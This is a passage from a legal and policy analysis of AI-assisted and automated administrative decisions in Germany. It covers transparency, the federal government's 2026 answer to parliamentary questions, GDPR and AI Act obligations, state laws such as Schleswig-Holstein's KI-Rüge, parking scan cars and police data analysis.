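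Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding information, because the authority chooses its supplier and can negotiate access before it signs the contract. The Data Ethics Commission recommends more open-source software partly for this reason. Heckmann accepts business secrets as a limit on open data, but wants authorities to design their procedures so that protected and public information are separate from the start. Authorities could then no longer refuse disclosure because separating the two would take too much work. For software, this might mean that the supplier keeps its code secret while the authority discloses the data used, the test results and the reasons for each decision.

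Effective legal protection doesn't require a human to review every case, which would leave little point in automating. If an authority sent out 100,000 notices and 2% of the recipients objected, officials would have to examine 2,000 cases. Authorities can also let the machine grant clear applications and leave refusals to officials, a practice that Ludwigs and Velling mention.

Reviewing decisions only on request misses people who don't understand the notice or are afraid to object. Random checks can find some of their cases. When an objection reveals an error in the program, the authority should search for everyone else affected and correct their notices. This is easier than tracing a careless official's mistakes, because a program has usually made the same mistake in every similar case.

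## How far current law and practice meet these demands

On 27 August 2026 the German federal government answered 23 questions about AI in administrative decisions from the AfD, the largest opposition party in the Bundestag. The AfD asked, among other things, which decisions are closed to AI, how the government stops officials from merely signing what software drafts, and how citizens can have the software's part in a decision reviewed. The government makes some commitments of its own in its answer, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), but on these three questions it mostly cites existing law.

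### The federal government's answer

The government's clearest commitment is that a human checks whatever AI produces and bears final responsibility for it. It also requires AI-assisted procedures to be traceable, justifiable and documented in the file. Guidelines agreed between the ministries set further limits. The AfD asked how binding such criteria are but got no answer to that question.

Documentation is the most useful of these commitments for citizens, who can inspect their files when they challenge a decision. But the government doesn't specify what has to go into the file. If an authority keeps only the final notice, nobody can later tell that software proposed a refusal and an official accepted it within seconds. To show that, the file would need to include the software's draft, the software version used and the official's changes.

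Heckmann's essay on open government and the Data Ethics Commission's report, which he co-signed, provide a standard for judging current practice. The commission wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment whenever the state uses an algorithmic system. The German federal government refers members of parliament to an online catalogue of its AI systems, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten. A catalogue helps people find out that a system exists, but they also need to know what can go wrong with it.

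The government put its list of studies and legal opinions on the limits of AI decisions, along with contractors and budgets, into an annex classified for official use. It withheld some intelligence service information entirely, because publication could expose the services' methods. That is a good reason to keep details of espionage software secret, but not any legal opinions on ordinary administrative decisions. Heckmann's view that citizens must know what the state decides and why supports publishing those opinions.

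The government names no area of administration that is closed to AI. It cites the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act and the conditions in §35a. It adds that the severity of an interference with fundamental rights matters and that it keeps the suitability of each area under review. The Data Ethics Commission didn't list forbidden areas either, so their positions on this point are closer than they first appear.

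They are further apart on decision support. When the government was asked how it distinguishes assistance, preparation of decisions, partial automation, full automation and AI agents, it replied that it follows the AI Act. But the Act sorts systems mainly by risk and purpose and doesn't define these five categories. The commission's distinction, based on how far software limits the official's freedom to decide, would have been a better answer.

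The government also assumes that a human is always responsible for an AI-assisted decision, and concludes that the existing rules on errors and liability still fit. This reasoning works for decision support as long as the official really decides. It doesn't cover fully automated administrative acts, which §35a allows and which the government mentions elsewhere in the document.

The government points to the general rules on administrative procedure and the administrative courts for legal protection. These rules do apply, but they don't expressly entitle anyone to learn how often a system makes mistakes in cases like theirs.

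### What European law adds

The ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. A law can make exceptions to it, but only with suitable safeguards. Alexander Roßnagel, Hesse's data protection commissioner, told a hearing in the state parliament that, at a minimum, people must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. A statute that only permits notices to be issued automatically therefore doesn't satisfy Article 22 on its own.

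People subject to such decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach the score, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. This comes close to the individual explanation that the Data Ethics Commission wanted. But the ruling doesn't help people in cases where an official made the real decision with some help from software.

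The AI Act covers part of that gap, since its duties can also apply when a human makes the final decision. The most important duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Software that only executes rules written by people generally falls outside the Act. A system that performs only a preparatory task may be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it profiles individuals. An AI agent that sorts documents for a housing benefit application could therefore be treated differently from one that rates the applicant.

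The original start date for most of the high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them. For the kinds of systems that matter most to public authorities, the new date is 2 December 2027:

| Rule | What it means for public authorities | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions need an exception and safeguards | May 2018 |
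| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring | February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People must be able to recognise that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent staff must oversee high-risk systems, and authorities must tell people when such systems help decide their case | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system | December 2027 |
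| AI Act, Article 86 | People can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main reasons were | Formally August 2026, but tied to the postponed high-risk rules |

The right to an explanation, in the last row, applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the part of the Act containing the rules that define those systems. They did not postpone the right itself, but someone refused a benefit in late 2026 can't safely rely on it.

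The postponement also weakens the federal government's answer to the question of how it prevents officials from just signing AI results. The government cited Article 14, which wouldn't apply for another fifteen months. Even then, Article 14 mainly requires developers to build systems that people can oversee, for instance by making users aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. It doesn't require an authority to measure how often its officials disagree with the software.

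Disclosure poses a similar problem. When the AfD asked how people can tell whether AI contributed to a decision, the government mentioned Article 50, which covers chatbots, deepfakes and certain published texts. It would not normally cover a notice drafted by software and checked by an official. The duty in Article 26 does fit, but it is among the postponed rules.

Article 27 is the closest match to the Data Ethics Commission's demand for risk assessments. Before using a high-risk system, an authority must work out who could be harmed, how, and what it will do if that happens. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, which is mostly open to the public. But systems already in use before the new rules start can have until August 2030 to comply, so they may go without such an assessment for years.

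### Bavaria, Schleswig-Holstein and Hesse

German states run most of the administration that citizens deal with, and their rules on automated decisions differ. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 has the most permissive wording, because its rule on automated acts doesn't exclude discretionary decisions. Authorities must still exercise discretion and comply with Article 22. Bavaria has also abolished the objection procedure for most decisions, so many people have to go straight to court without a second official looking at their case. If Bavaria automated discretionary decisions, it would therefore need another way to involve a human.

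Schleswig-Holstein has the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz, which Heckmann and Rachut discuss in their commentary chapter. The state government first proposed it to the state parliament as an efficiency measure, on the grounds that paper files, repetitive typing and posted letters waste staff time and make public offices less attractive employers. The parliamentary committee's version applies to "data-driven" technologies, a narrower and more useful target than the "automatic devices" of §35a. The state also introduced the KI-Rüge, a complaint that lets the recipient of an automated decision demand that a human examine the case.

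The state government followed in 2026 with a bill to speed up digitalisation in general. Even the digital rights group Digitalcourage supports the bill's aim of a faster and simpler administration in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026). The dispute in Germany is much more about what people get in return for losing the official who handled their case than about whether to digitise.

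In Hesse, the Greens proposed to copy the KI-Rüge in their bill on AI in administration. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the digital committee heard experts on the proposal on 6 November 2025. Heckmann was not on the list of speakers. Roßnagel supported the complaint, reasoning that a human would probably have to spend time examining and reissuing the act in only a few cases, while automation saves time in many. Peter Parycek of the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS liked that the complaint restarts the procedure, so citizens would get a faster first decision without losing a stage of appeal.

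The experts disagreed about the bill's exception for discretionary decisions that follow a settled practice. Parycek welcomed it as efficient, but Philipp Richter, from the data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, was sceptical because lawyers normally decide case by case whether only one lawful choice remains. Richter has the better legal argument, because somebody still has to spot the unusual cases. The KI-Rüge makes mistakes easier to correct, but only for people who notice them.

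Richter also made the most practical proposal for decision support. He expected busy offices to do the bill's plausibility check quickly and badly, so he wanted a checklist of specific checks that officials must carry out and document. A signature alone would no longer be enough. He thought a plausibility check could be adequate when AI has only compiled the facts, but that the official must do more when it has also applied the law or prepared a discretionary choice. His proposal is more precise than anything in the federal answer and would give a court something to examine.

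Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at TU Darmstadt, found the bill too cautious. He pointed out that many AI systems can be explained and that calling them all "black boxes" is out of date. He suggested two levels of transparency, with a plain explanation for everyone and technical documentation for specialists. That would suit most recipients, as long as those who challenge a decision can get the technical documentation. He also warned against making administrative acts void because of errors that didn't change the result. Whether an error changed the result is much easier to establish for a fixed fee than for a discretionary decision.

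At the time of the hearing, the bill was still an opposition draft, and its safeguards bind Hessian authorities only if the state parliament enacts them. Roßnagel's case for legislation doesn't depend on this bill. The AI Act leaves data protection law unchanged, and that law has no specific rules on AI, so authorities lack clear permission, for example, to train language models on their own files. Hamburg has passed a law that gives such permission, and Berlin was preparing one.

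### Parking checks and police data

Heckmann co-authored expert statements for two legislative procedures in 2026. The first, written with Klauser and Bronner, was for the Bundestag's transport committee on the fifth amendment of the Road Traffic Act. The CDU/CSU group had invited Heckmann to the hearing on 23 February, but he fell ill and the committee received a detailed written statement instead, according to the Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 21. Sitzung* (2026). We can't infer from a governing party's invitation whether an expert supports its bill. The arguments below come from speakers at the hearing and from general constitutional law, not from Heckmann.

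The amendment creates a nationwide legal basis for scan cars. The think tank Agora Verkehrswende (2026), which favours scan cars, explains that they drive past parked vehicles, photograph the number plates and compare them with a digital list of parking permits. Kerstin Hurek of the motoring club ACE told the committee that almost one in five urban accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists is connected with parking. Scan cars could keep crossings and cycle paths clear even where towns are short of staff.

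The main objection is that a scan car checks everyone to find a few offenders. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an automatic number plate check interferes with the right to control one's data even if it finds nothing. The law therefore has to limit what the cars collect and how long the data can be kept. The bill provided for converting plates into hash values, strings of characters that stand in for the plate. Roman Ringwald, a lawyer who advises municipalities, opposed writing one technology into a statute meant to last for years. He also wanted staff to be able to check a vehicle again knowing its plate number.

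Protecting privacy conflicts here with correcting mistakes. A disabled driver may have a valid paper permit behind the windscreen that isn't in the digital list, so the software classifies the car as illegally parked. A human check would fix this, but the checker needs to know which car to look at. Keeping plates briefly for suspected violations, and deleting all others at once, seems a fair compromise.

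§35a wouldn't protect this driver, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the prosecution of minor offences. The driver would have to contest a formal fine under separate rules, within two weeks instead of a month. This makes a human check before the fine goes out even more important. The Bundestag passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) with changes on 26 March. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 8 May, according to Agora Verkehrswende.

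The second statement, written with Klauser and Ziegler, was on Schleswig-Holstein's bill on new police powers, which the state government introduced in March 2026. The civil liberties group freiheitsfoo (2026) opposed the bill in a statement that covers data analysis and biometric identification, among other things. In August 2026 the parliament was still receiving comments on the bill.

A 2023 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court on laws in Hesse and Hamburg sets the standard for police data analysis. The software used for this links records that the police collected for different purposes, and can turn a witness or victim into a suspect because of whom they know. The court allowed such analysis only if there is a sufficiently serious danger or if the data and methods are strictly limited. It considered learning systems particularly intrusive because officers and courts may be unable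 to retrace how these systems reach a result.

Supporters of such powers can reasonably say that police already hold the data and that searching it by hand may take too long to prevent an attack. But someone whom police software wrongly links to a crime may never learn of it, unlike someone who receives a fee notice, and so has no opportunity to use the KI-Rüge. Their protection depends on logged searches, regular checks by an independent data protection authority and, where possible, notification afterwards.
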